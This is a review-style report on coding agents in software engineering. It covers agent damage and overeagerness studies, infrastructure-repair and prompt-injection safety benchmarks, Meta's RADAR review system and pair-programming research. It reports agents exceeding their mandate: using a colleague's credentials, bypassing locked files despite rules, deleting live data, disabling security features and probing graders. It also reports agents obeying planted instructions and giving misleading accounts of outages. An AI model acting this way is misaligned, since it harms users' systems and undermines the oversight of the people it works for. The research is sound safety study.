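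Damage was more likely to extend to the wider project or outside systems when developers used agents from the command line than when they used them inside a code editor. Of the cases of damage in command-line sessions, 31% affected the wider project, for example through a deployment or a commit to the wrong branch, compared with 13% in editors. A further 8% affected outside systems, compared with 2% in editors. Tang and colleagues suggest that command-line agents do more deployment and version-control work. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the setting alone may not explain the gap.

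Misalignment became less frequent per developer message over the period. The share of cases involving broken rules or inaccurate reports rose, while the share involving faulty code fell. The study does not compare models because most of the logs don't record which model was used.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three newer models, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in similar conditions. They cut 100 real sessions partway through and had a second model play the user from that point, steering toward a situation that might tempt the agent to overstep. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models' average scores for exceeding their mandate were between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten continuations got the lowest score. The situation mattered more than the model. When a push failed and a colleague's credentials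 were in a nearby file, agents used them in only 1% to 6% of sessions. Kimi K3 was about twice as likely as the next model to treat a question such as "why is this slow?" as an instruction to change something.

In another situation, the agent needed to edit a locked file. After the researchers added a written rule against bypassing such locks, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing them entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. The perfect result in the 384 operations runs may not extend to every model or to long sessions with many rules.

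### Repairs that work but leave something behind

Coding agents also repair servers, databases and networks. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of harness and model on 12 such repairs, with three attempts at each. The models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3, but none from OpenAI. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks that the service worked again, 80.9% of the checks that the repair survived a restart, and 38.9% of the checks that they had cleaned up afterward.

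The cleanup checks come from only two tasks, so the last figure describes those tasks more than agents in general. One task reproduces an incident at a university computing centre, where engineers rebuilt a server and its new identity did not match the central registry. Agents often restored the flow of data, but in 53 of 54 attempts they left behind a marker showing that the incident was still open. The other attempt, with Grok 4.5, closed the incident, which shows that an agent could find the marker. Agents could also have discovered most of the durability failures, for example by checking whether a network setting was saved to disk or would be lost at the next restart. But an agent would have to ask the team whether a colleague still needs the incident open for an investigation.

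The researchers also had a model search the logs of 515 attempts for dangerous commands, and it flagged 27 of 16,511. In 22 of these, the agent was probing the test's grading system, for example by running the grading script or fetching the published solution. Three were destructive shortcuts, including the deletion of live copies of data that the agent was supposed to repair. The other two switched off a security feature across a group of servers to get around a single faulty profile.

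Gao and colleagues warn that an unflagged run is not necessarily safe, even when the count is only two destructive or bypassing shortcuts per several thousand commands. They recorded what the review flagged, not everything it examined and cleared. One task in their results shows what such a count can miss. The agent has to recover data from a log file that sits beside a damaged database. Opening the database before copying the log can erase the pages needed for the recovery, though it looks like a harmless way to inspect the database. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this mistake in at least one attempt, but only two combinations have any command flagged as destructive.

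Agents can also fix a failure after misdiagnosing it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) injected 90 kinds of failure into live test systems and asked agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Kimi K2.5 to diagnose and then fix them. After a wrong diagnosis, agents still fixed the failure in 22% to 62% of cases, either because a standard remedy happened to work or because they kept trying. They tended to blame the first plausible anomaly, and in several runs they found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it. A person who sees the service running again and reads the agent's account of the outage may therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how to prevent another.

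### Finishing a task and finishing it safely

An agent can deliver exactly what the user asked for and do something harmful in the process. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) measured the two outcomes separately. They took 76 ordinary office and file-handling tasks and planted a malicious instruction in each of 328 test cases, for example in an uploaded document, a web page or an add-on tool. One program checked whether the agent had produced the required result, and another checked for signs that it had attempted or carried out a forbidden action, such as leaking data.

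Across 20 combinations of harness and model, 4,461 of 6,560 runs were unsafe. The agent completed the task in 4,344 (97%) of the unsafe runs and about 86% of the remaining runs, so completing the task did not indicate that a run was safe. The tests covered two American models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three Chinese models, Qwen3.7-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3.

In most cases the agent could have noticed that the instruction came from a file or a tool and not from the user. When the attacker had altered the user's own message, the agent could not have detected the attack from the instruction's source, and would have had to judge the instruction by its content or ask for confirmation.

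*SABER* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks in projects that keep their state between steps, shows that agents can cause harm even without an attacker. Across 9,308 runs, agents completed the task but caused harm in 41.6% and completed it safely in 20.7%. On tasks with no attacker, 68.3% of runs ended in harm, because the agent chose an unsafe way to do a legitimate job.

### Why these are not production incident rates

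Researchers chose the tasks in these tests to expose mistakes, so a team can't use a figure such as 46.3% to predict how often its own agent will cause an incident. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, only a quarter of the requests name the exact target, and nobody knows the proportion in ordinary work. The rate of safe success among runs in which the agent acted ranged from 67.9% to 8.6% depending on that factor, so a different mix of requests would give a very different average. Every case in *AgentS4D* contains an attack, although most working days don't involve one.

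The tests also remove protections that many teams have. In the operations tasks of Ji and colleagues, no one approved commands or was available to say which branch was meant. The researchers caution against using their results to predict how systems with human approval would perform. A violation in a test is also less serious than an incident. Deleting the wrong stale branch counts as a full violation, though its owner might be able to restore it in a minute.

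Other features of the tests could make production look safer than it is. Scoring ends soon after the agent stops, so the score would miss a late fee that angers customers a month later. The answer key covers only the harms its writers thought of. An agent that finds the grading script, as some did in *InfraBench*, can also score well without solving the problem.

The recorded sessions are closer to ordinary use, but they don't establish how often agents cause lasting damage in production either. They contain eleven episodes of lasting damage in 20,574 sessions, or about one in 1,900. That count includes only damage that a developer mentioned to the agent, in public projects whose owners chose to share their logs, and many of those projects may have had no users to harm. The researchers' model also matched the experts' judgement of severity only 64% of the time, and with just eleven episodes,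 a few misjudgements could change the rate considerably.

The newest agents in these studies ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, which are no longer the strongest available. Comparisons within a study are more likely to hold for newer models than the rates it reports. For example, the advantage of naming the exact target appeared with both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A team can test this on its own agent by giving it the same task twice, with and without the target named.

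## Deciding which changes need a person's approval

Coding agents can produce diffs faster than engineers can read them. At Meta, the number of diffs per developer rose by 51% in a year, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 80% of that growth to agents. The diffs that people submitted also doubled in length. Some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review, and the share that reviewers reached within 24 hours was falling.

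DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because routine changes then take reviewers' attention away from risky ones. An organisation can avoid this by sorting changes before anyone reads them. Meta does this with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which lets some changes merge into the shared code without human approval and sends the others to reviewers.

### How RADAR sorts a diff

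RADAR first checks where a diff came from. Some diffs come from a deterministic codemod, a program that makes the same mechanical edit across many files, such as renaming a function. Engineers approve the program once, and its diffs then skip the risk score and the model's review. Other codemods use a language model to write each edit, so their output varies and every diff goes through the later stages. A third source is RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance. It works from runbooks, prewritten prompts that each cover one kind of task, such as deleting code that no longer runs. The remaining diffs come from people, though agents may have written some of the code in them.

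Meta next applies fixed eligibility rules. Over the previous 60 days, a RACER runbook must have caused no production incidents and had a minimum number of diffs merged. Engineers must have undone few of those diffs, and reviewers must have rejected few of its diffs. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 diffs. Meta can bar a runbook permanently, and it excludes any whose name contains "test" so that an agent doesn't alter tests without human oversight. People qualify through their role or recent contributions, and they must also belong to a rotation of engineers who respond to production problems.

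The rules exclude open-source code, code that already requires an additional review, and code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), a 2002 United States law on companies' financial reporting. These exclusions apply regardless of who wrote the diff or how low its risk score is.

Most of the remaining diffs then need a low enough Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta sets the limits as percentiles. A P5 limit admits only the 5% of diffs with the lowest scores, and a P50 limit admits the lowest-scoring half.

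| Source of the diff | Usual risk limit | Does a model read each diff? | What Meta vets beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | None | No | The codemod itself |
| Codemod that uses a language model | P20 | Yes | The codemod's configuration |
| RACER runbook | P50 if it is on an approved list, otherwise P20 | Yes | The runbook's 60-day record |
| Person | P5 | Yes | The author's role and on-call duties |

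People face the strictest limit, probably because their work varies more than a runbook's. A runbook repeats one narrow task, so its record over the last two months is good evidence about its next diff, whereas a person's next diff could be for any task. Organisations within Meta can change the limits. One has in effect switched off the score for automated diffs and relies on the next stage instead.

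In that stage, a language model reads the code, and the diff passes only if the model places every change in a safe category, such as formatting, added tests or the removal of dead code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security weakness or a complicated change disqualifies the diff. For automated diffs, the model also checks that no business logic requiring human judgement has changed. The model assigns the confidence score itself, and Adams and colleagues do not report how often a diff that scores 8 turns out to be safe.

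The final validation consists of deterministic checks, such as builds and tests, that don't rely on a model's judgement. An approved automated diff then waits for a set time, during which a person can reject it, and lands even if nobody has looked at it. A diff written by a person can land as soon as it passes, with a human review afterwards, and a second, stricter set of criteria can waive that review. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer before landing it.

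Suppose a developer at Meta submitted the late-fee change, which alters one number in a billing rule. If someone has marked the billing code as falling under SOX, the eligibility rules send the diff to a person before any model reads it. Otherwise, such a small edit could get a low risk score, and the outcome would depend on whether the review model identifies the number as something promised to customers.

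### What RADAR's results can show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, handling up to 25,000 in a day. Engineers reverted the diffs it landed at one third the rate of other diffs, and those it landed caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

These ratios do not show that machine review is better than human review, because RADAR selects diffs that are unlikely to cause trouble and leaves the rest to people. To compare the two kinds of review, Meta would have to take diffs that pass RADAR's checks, send a random half of them to human reviewers as well, and count the incidents in each half. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign diffs at random.

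The ratios also depend on which diffs Meta counted. RADAR's rates cover all the diffs it reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. If none of those reached production, and the comparison rates cover only landed diffs, RADAR's revert rate per landed diff would be slightly more than half that of other diffs, a much smaller advantage. Its incident rate would still be very low, at about one thirty-first that of other diffs.

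According to a footnote, domain experts examined every incident and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". RADAR is meant to land diffs that no human has reviewed, so this probably means the experts thought a reviewer would not have caught any of the incidents. That would be a useful finding, because people who already know what went wrong tend to overestimate how easy it was to spot. But the paper doesn't give the experts' criteria or the number of incidents, and "none" would be weak evidence if there were only a few. Even if the experts are right, they judged only diffs that had already passed as low-risk, so their verdict doesn't show what reviewers catch in riskier ones.

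The paper reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time cannot fall by more than 100%. If the figure means that human-reviewed diffs take 330% longer, the reduction is about 77%. If it means that they take 3.3 times as long, the reduction is about 70%. The paper also reports a 35% fall in median review time, which is arithmetically possible. Neither figure shows how much faster the same diff would have been with RADAR, since easy diffs tend to close sooner anyway.

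Meta also relaxed the risk limit from P25 to P50 during the rollout. RADAR now approves about 60% of eligible diffs, and Adams and colleagues conclude that the looser limit did not reduce safety. However, they do not report the earlier approval rate or separate incident rates for the two periods, and they acknowledge that other rules may have changed at the same time. Another company would have better grounds for relaxing its limit if it recorded approval and incident rates before and after each change.

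### The harmful changes that a score misses

The paper explains the Diff Risk Score with an example in which flagging 10% of diffs catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a company has 10,000 diffs, of which 20 are harmful.

| | Diffs | Harmful diffs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 83 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 8 | 1 in 1,125 |

Before any review, the flagged diffs are more than 13 times as likely to be harmful as the others. The same kind of difference could explain a large part of RADAR's one-fiftieth ratio.

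Having people review the flagged diffs is clearly worthwhile, since they see 12 of the 20 harmful diffs while reading only a tenth of the total. Even if they catch all 12, which is optimistic, the other 8 can still reach production. Reading the remaining 9,000 diffs would take 1,500 hours at ten minutes each, and a random sample of 450 would probably include none of the 8.

The unflagged diffs therefore need protection that doesn't depend on a person reading them, such as tests, gradual release, monitoring and quick rollback. People can still learn from misses by tracing each incident to the diff that caused it and checking whether the score had flagged it. If most incidents come from unflagged diffs, the company should lower the threshold or retrain the model.

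The 60% figure may be too high. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested earlier versions of the score on Meta's past diffs. The version then in use caught 27.9% of incident-causing diffs when it flagged the riskiest 10%. The best new model caught 1.52 times as many, or about 42%. In the example, that would put 8 or 9 harmful diffs in the flagged group and 11 or 12 outside it. When the new model flagged the riskier half, it caught about 89%, so the other half, which P50 would admit, contained about one in nine of the harmful diffs. Meta may have improved the score since then.

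Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, has built a similar tool. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, tested it on 2,980 past changes, 149 of which had caused incidents. The tool flagged roughly 117 of the harmful changes (79%) and missed 32. It also raised about nine false alarms, so 93% of its flags were correct. About 5% of Prime Video's changes lead to an incident, a much higher rate than in the example above. At that rate, 500 of every 10,000 changes would be harmful, and the tool would miss about 106 of them.

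The study also suggests that the size of a diff is a poor guide to its importance. A version of the tool that used only measures of size, such as lines added or deleted, found 61% of the harmful changes, and just over half its flags were correct. A version that used only the structure of the code, such as how deeply conditions are nested, found 78%, and 85% of its flags were correct. The researchers also gave a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, six labelled examples and asked it to judge the changes itself. It found nearly as many harmful changes as the full tool, but only 16% of its flags were correct, and more than 600 were false alarms. Newer models may do better. Kurup and colleagues intend the tool to alert engineers, who would then decide whether to deploy. Because they tested it on past changes, the results don't show how engineers would respond to its warnings.

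A score of this kind estimates how likely an incident is, not how much damage it would do. A migration with a small chance of destroying the customer table may deserve a person's attention more than a layout change that will probably break a page. The score also applies only to diffs, so a command an agent runs directly on the live database gets no score. Configuration changes are another gap. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that they cause a large share of incidents and that Meta has begun building separate models to predict their risk.

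### Sorting by system

A company can instead require extra approval for every change to certain systems. After the outages at its online shop in March 2026, Amazon reportedly did this for 90 days. According to Canadian Occupational Safety, which cites reports of internal documents, this "code safety reset" covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems that customers rely on directly, including ordering and payments. To add "controlled friction", Amazon required engineers who changed one of these systems to get additional approvals, document the change and pass automated reliability checks.

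This approach assigns review based on the system a change touches, so nobody has to predict which diff will fail. The late-fee change would get extra review because it touches billing, even if its one altered number looks harmless. A corrected typo on the payment page would also get extra review. A fault in an unlisted system can still harm a listed one, for example if a minor service supplies the prices that the order page displays.

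Meta used a similar method during code freezes, when its experts chose parts of the codebase and blocked every diff that touched them. Abreu and colleagues explain that the list needed constant upkeep and also blocked diffs that only edited comments, which cannot cause an incident. The Diff Risk Score replaced it. Meta says that during a major event in 2024, the score let engineers land more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". RADAR combines risk scoring with a rule about systems, the exclusion of SOX code.

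A third way to sort changes, reportedly used at Amazon, is by who made them and with what tool. According to the Financial Times' account of a briefing note, quoted by Orosz (2026) in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

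The denial is consistent with the reported reset, which applied to a system whether or not anyone had used AI to change it. It is harder to reconcile with the briefing note, unless Amazon dropped or narrowed the rule before putting it into practice. Amazon also told Canadian Occupational Safety that it was inaccurate to suggest these engineers needed senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. That statement doesn't rule out a sign-off requirement for some of those changes.

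Requiring approval only for AI-assisted changes would not shorten the approval queue much, because most professional developers now use agents. Engineers would also have to decide whether the rule applies when they only follow an AI tool's advice. An engineer had followed such advice in the one incident that Amazon says involved AI tools.

### Whether more sign-off prevents failures

There is little evidence that extra approvals prevent outages. Most of it concerns change approval boards, groups outside the team that decide whether a change may go ahead. *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, published by Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which analysed industry surveys from 2014 to 2017. In those surveys, teams that needed outside approval delivered changes more slowly and less often, and took longer to restore service after a failure. Outside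 approval was not correlated with how often changes failed.

In 2019, DORA similarly found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with fewer failed changes. It suggests that such review might even do harm, because when approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, so more can go wrong at once.

These findings are correlations, and they may hide a benefit of approval boards. DORA notes that organisations often respond to instability by adding approvals, so teams with boards may have had less reliable systems to begin with. A board could then prevent some failures and still leave its team no better than average. The surveys also predate coding agents, which can produce far more changes for a board to consider.

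The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that boards at the financial firms it examined approved more than 90% of major changes, and that some had not rejected a single change in 2019. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023), which quotes the regulator, argues that a board that approves everything is not a control. But a board can also make engineers prepare more carefully or drop a bad change before submitting it, and the rejection rate would not show either effect.

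In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report an experiment at Meta that randomly gave an extra reviewer to about half of 15,794 diffs (proposed code changes) from the riskiest 5%. Authors who tried to land a diff with an extra reviewer without approval from that reviewer, or from another highly recommended one, saw a warning, which they could bypass by giving a reason. Reviewers did not reject measurably more diffs, but authors abandoned 13% more, and 9.56% more diffs ended below the high-risk threshold. The time from publishing a diff to closing it rose by only 0.45%.

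The trial is better evidence than the surveys because diffs got the extra reviewer at random. However, it measured behaviour and risk scores, not incidents. Authors knew that the score had flagged their diff, so some may have found ways to lower the score without making the change safer. Some of the diffs they abandoned may also have been useful.

Who gives the approval probably matters as well. Engineers complained that the extra reviewer often wasn't the right person for the diff. In a second trial, Paraspatki and colleagues gave more weight to experience with the same files and work with the author when choosing reviewers, and the chosen reviewers made 9.94% more comments. DORA similarly objects that approval board members may be too far removed from a change to understand its implications. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management was associated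 with better availability, but that sending every change to a board was not. This suggests asking fewer people to approve fewer changes, and choosing people who know the code.

DORA's newest report, Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), is a guide to calculating the financial return on AI tools. It warns that code written faster with AI can pile up waiting for manual security review, and that testing and change approval have to scale to match. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the previous year's finding that AI increased the amount of software teams delivered but often reduced stability. The new report treats that instability as a cost of adopting AI and, according to InfoQ (2026), calls it an "instability tax".

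RADAR's boldest step is landing diffs that no person has read, and none of this research tests whether that is safe. DORA's findings are a reason to doubt approval boards, but DORA argues for replacing outside approval with review by a colleague, backed by automated checks.

### Changes that need a second person at any risk score

Some rules require separate approval even for a change that is very unlikely to fail. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting, and one common control is that nobody can both write and approve a change to the software that produces the accounts. PCI DSS, the card payment industry's security standard, requires that when people review a company's own code before release, the reviewer is not the author and management approves the result.

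These rules guard against dishonesty as well as error. An engineer could write a small, well-tested diff that sends a fraction of each refund to a private account. It would cause no outage, so a model trained on past outages would be unlikely to flag it, but a second person reviewing the diff might question the extra account.

The second person can be a peer who works with the code rather than a member of an approval board. DORA recommends meeting the requirement through peer review and recording the comments and approvals in the team's development platform, so that an auditor can see who approved what.

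If an agent wrote the diff, the purpose of the rule suggests that the developer who gave it the task should not approve the change, since otherwise one person would both request and accept it. A second model's approval probably doesn't solve this if the same developer can change that model's instructions or overrule it.

A second engineer's approval of the late-fee change would satisfy the rule, but that engineer may know no more than the first about which customers' contracts promise thirty days.

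## Choosing between pair programming, pairing with an agent and delegating to one

An engineer who approves the late-fee change sees a finished diff and has to guess the reasoning behind it. A colleague sitting beside the author could have asked, before any code was written, whether all customers pay on the same terms. In pair programming, a second person is there for the whole job, and teams have long argued about whether that is worth the extra working hours. Coding agents have made possible arrangements that take fewer working hours, and many developers also call working with an agent "pairing".

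### How two people program together

In pair programming, two developers work on one task at one computer, or remotely in a shared editor. The driver types, while the navigator reads along, asks questions and thinks ahead. Wynne, drawing on more than twenty years of the practice in *Pair Programming in the Age of Agents*, writes that pairs swap roles regularly and usually work test-first, writing a small test and then the code that passes it. Practitioners call pairing "continuous code review" because the navigator checks each line as it appears.

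Suppose a pair takes on the late-fee change. The driver changes thirty to fourteen and says, "So this covers every business customer." The navigator asks whether that includes those on older contracts. Neither knows, so they ask the accounts department before going further. A reviewer could ask the same question, but probably a day later, about code that its author considers finished.

The navigator can challenge that assumption only because the driver said it aloud. *The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dybå and colleagues, 2009) cites several studies that attribute the success of pairing to the amount of talking it requires, not to the two roles. If that is right, a developer who types "make the late fee fourteen days" to an agent loses much of the benefit, because a short instruction explains nothing. But even a pair that talks will make the same mistake as one person if neither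 partner thinks of the contracts.

### What a second programmer costs and improves

Hannay and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared pairs with people working alone. Thirteen of them used only students. To make the results comparable, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, which measure how much results vary between programmers or pairs. On average, pairs' work was 0.33 standard deviations better, and they finished 0.54 standard deviations sooner. They also used 0.52 standard deviations more working time in total, though the range around that estimate includes zero. Leaving out the experiments that compared whole teams raises the difference in working time to 0.85.

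Pair programming may improve quality less than it appears to, because small experiments with disappointing results seem to be missing from the published record. When Hannay and colleagues filled in six presumed missing experiments, the estimated gain in quality fell from 0.33 to 0.07, too little to distinguish from zero. However, a different version of the same correction indicated that no experiments were missing. Individual results also varied widely, and the researchers concluded that it makes little sense to ask whether pairing is better in general, because the answer depends on who is pairing and what they are working on.

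In the largest of the experiments, reported in *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise*, Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues (2007) hired 295 professional consultants for a day each. They had 98 pairs and 99 individuals make changes to one of two small Java systems. The table gives the pairs' results relative to the individuals'.

| Group | Time to finish | Person-hours | Correct solutions |
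|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −8% | +84% | +7% |
| Simpler system | −20% | +60% | −16% |
| More complex system | +6% | +112% | +48% |
| Juniors | +5% | +111% | +73% |
| Intermediates | −28% | +43% | +4% |
| Seniors | −9% | +83% | −8% |

The small overall gains in speed and correctness could be due to chance, as could the fall in correctness on the simpler system. The 84% increase in effort, the 48% gain in correctness on the complex system and the 20% time saving on the simpler one were statistically significant.

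Juniors working on the complex system gained the most from pairing. Alone, they solved 34% of the tasks correctly. In pairs, they solved about 85%, a 149% improvement and slightly more than the 81% seniors solved alone. Hannay and colleagues suggest that explaining their ideas to each other made juniors reason about the whole system, as experts do, and kept them from getting lost in details.

The two systems had only a few hundred lines each, and Arisholm and colleagues expect that pairs might do better on larger tasks and with more time together. A student experiment by Vanhanen and Lassenius partly supports this. Three teams of pairs and two teams of solo programmers each spent 400 hours on the same project, and pairing took much more effort than solo work on the first tasks but only slightly more later. The pairs wrote code with fewer defects, but they tested the complete system less carefully,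 and their delivered systems had more defects. Vanhanen and Lassenius suspected that the pairs had relied too much on having checked each other's work.

All these experiments predate coding agents. An agent writes in minutes the code that used to take most of a session to type, so a second person's time makes up a larger share of the total work.

### Four ways to share the work

A team that uses agents can still have two people write a change themselves. One person can also steer an agent live, giving it one step at a time and looking at each result, or delegate the whole task and review what comes back. Two people can work with one agent together. The table shows what each arrangement makes possible.

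| Arrangement | Who holds the context | When someone can notice an error | Who must explain the change | Who understands it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Both people | As they write each line | Each partner, to the other | Both |
| One person steering an agent | The person, who passes it on in pieces | After each step | The person, to a later reviewer | The person, if they read each step |
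| One person delegating | The person, but the agent gets only what the request and files contain | When the work comes back, or earlier if a test fails | The person, who may have only the diff and the agent's summary to go on | Perhaps nobody, until someone studies the diff |
| Two people sharing an agent | Both people, who pass it on in pieces | After each step, by either person | Each partner, to the other, before they accept the agent's work | Both, if they discuss it |

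In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers at Microsoft use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects they had worked on before. The developers abandoned four issues for outside reasons and solved 16 of the other 29 to their own satisfaction. Those who steered the agent by splitting an issue into steps succeeded more often than those who delegated the issue by handing over the whole description at once.

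Splitting the work took more effort, 11 prompts per issue compared with seven, but it also gave the agent more of the developer's knowledge. When developers working in steps asked for code, 64% of their prompts contained knowledge that was in neither the issue nor the error messages, compared with 47% for those who handed over the whole issue. One developer told the agent that the project doesn't usually set an upper bound, apparently on a software version. Developers shared much of this knowledge while correcting the agent, after it had produced something that didn't fit. Seeing a wrong result often reminds developers of a rule they wouldn't have thought to write down beforehand.

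The developers chose their own approach, so those who worked in steps may have differed from the others in other ways. The agent also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap on issues where everything the agent needs is in the code, but not on issues where it needs information it can't find.

Developers can drift from steering an agent to delegating to it without deciding to. The developers in Kumar's study, most of them new to agents, followed the agent's work live after 84% of their prompts. The more experienced developers interviewed by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu rarely watched. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) reports an experiment with 24 developers that compared two versions of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that answers questions and an agent that does the work. With the agent, developers shifted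 from active collaboration to passive supervision.

Experienced developers generally keep control of an agent and review its work, according to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which observed 13 sessions and surveyed 99 developers. How well a delegated change gets checked seems to depend on who delegated it. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted pull requests written by agents and found that a project's core developers reviewed in more depth, while occasional contributors tended to merge even when checks were incomplete.

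### Who understands the code afterwards

When a change fails in production, someone has to work out what it did. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent has written for them. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web version of tic-tac-toe with two moves per turn. Half used Aider, an agent that edits the files directly, with GPT-4.1 as its model. The others used a chatbot that gave only short generic examples, so they had to write the code themselves.

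The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered twelve questions, such as which functions their own code contained and what would happen if a certain line changed, without being able to look through the code. The agent's users scored much lower, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Finally, everyone extended their own program with only the chatbot to help. The agent's users started from better code but did little better than the others.

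Careful review was associated with better understanding. Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically. Only seven students worked file by file, and they already knew more about web programming than the others. They still scored lower on average than the students who had written their own code.

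Professionals who know a codebase well may lose less than students with an unfamiliar task. Still, the result suggests that developers can approve a diff without understanding it. A developer who delegated the late-fee change and accepted the agent's work may struggle to explain to a complaining customer which invoices the new rule affects.

### Accepting an answer and understanding it

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Saarland University, examined how people learn from a human partner and from an AI tool. The researchers recorded 19 computer science students adding database functions to a password manager in 45-minute sessions. Twelve worked in six pairs without AI, and the other seven worked alone with GitHub Copilot while thinking aloud.

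The researchers divided the talk into episodes, which start when someone needs or offers a piece of knowledge, and classified them by how they ended. In *assimilation*, the person understands the answer, for instance by putting it in their own words. In *trust*, the person accepts it without fully understanding it. The study's example is a remark like "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." In the late-fee case, a navigator who replies "fourteen days, unless the contract says otherwise" has assimilated the rule, while one who replies "fine with me" has trusted the driver.

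Episodes ended in trust more than twice as often with Copilot as with a human partner. Welter and colleagues observed that students often accepted Copilot's suggestions, assuming the code would work. Nobody can check everything, and it makes sense to trust a colleague who built the billing system, but Copilot had no such history with the project.

About one in eight episodes between human partners ended because the pair got sidetracked, which almost never happened with Copilot. Copilot also reminded students of the command that makes a database change permanent, which many had forgotten. After seeing it in one suggestion, they realised that their other functions needed it too.

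The study used an old version of Copilot that ran on Codex, the model behind its 2021 release, and offered suggestions as the student typed. Students had no convenient way to ask it a question, let alone have it run tests or edit several files. A current agent can explain its code on request, which could increase assimilation, and is right more often, which could increase trust. But the students who used Aider understood their code less well even though they had summaries of its edits, so having an explanation available doesn't seem to be enough.

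Part of the difference may also come from the method. A person with a partner has a reason to say "I get it", while a person thinking aloud alone may understand a suggestion and move on without saying so. One researcher classified the episodes, and others checked a sample. Mistakes in the exercise had no consequences.

### Adding a second person to an agent

*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a human partner changes how people use AI. Twenty computer science students, in ten pairs who already knew each other, each worked in three ways: alone with an AI assistant, with their partner and one shared assistant, and with their partner while each had a private assistant. They had 17 minutes for each problem. The assistant, based on GPT-4.1-mini, mainly gave hints and could reveal lines of code when a student asked, so it was not a full agent.

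When students worked alone, the AI wrote an estimated 23.1% of the code they submitted. When they worked with a partner, it wrote 1.4% if the pair shared an assistant and 1.2% if each partner had a private one. The estimate for students working alone is very uncertain (4.4% to 66.5%), but the difference between working alone and with a partner was statistically significant.

Several students said they took more care because their partner could see what they asked the AI. Students also felt more responsible for understanding a suggestion before using it when they shared an assistant, with an average rating of 6.05 out of 7, compared with 2.80 when they worked alone. But being watched can't fully explain the low share of AI-written code, because the share was just as low with private assistants, where the responsibility rating was only 2.60. A simpler explanation is that students with a partner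 had someone else to ask. Requests for information made up 35% of what students said when alone with the AI, but only 12% to 14% when they had a partner.

Working with a human partner did not always prevent heavy reliance on the AI. One pair still took 56% of its code from the AI. The two barely talked, which one of them attributed to habit.

A team whose agents write most of the code needs the second person to notice when the agent is wrong, and using less AI-written code is not a goal in itself. Daryanto and colleagues did not measure whether a partner catches the agent's mistakes, but they found that students gave reasons for their proposals when they had a partner and never did when they were alone with the AI. In the late-fee example, giving reasons brought out the contract question.

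*If You Think AI Made You a 10x Developer*, an article from the software consultancy Atomic Object, argues for having two people work with one agent. Writing code by hand used to give developers time for second thoughts. An agent's output arrives quickly and looks finished, so a developer can easily accept a design without noticing that they have chosen it. A partner's questions restore some of that time, and two people will later remember why the code looks as it does. The article bases this on experience rather than measurements. However, an earlier study summarised in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) found that developers liked AI tools when working alone but could experience them as interruptions when pairing with a person.

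There is little evidence on professionals who share a current agent. Freie Universität Berlin's Human+AI Pair Programming Group has studied human pairs since 2004 and believes it has the world's largest research collection of recordings from real industrial sessions. It says its collection of sessions with AI is much smaller so far, and it is asking developers for more.

### Do pairing habits carry over to agents?

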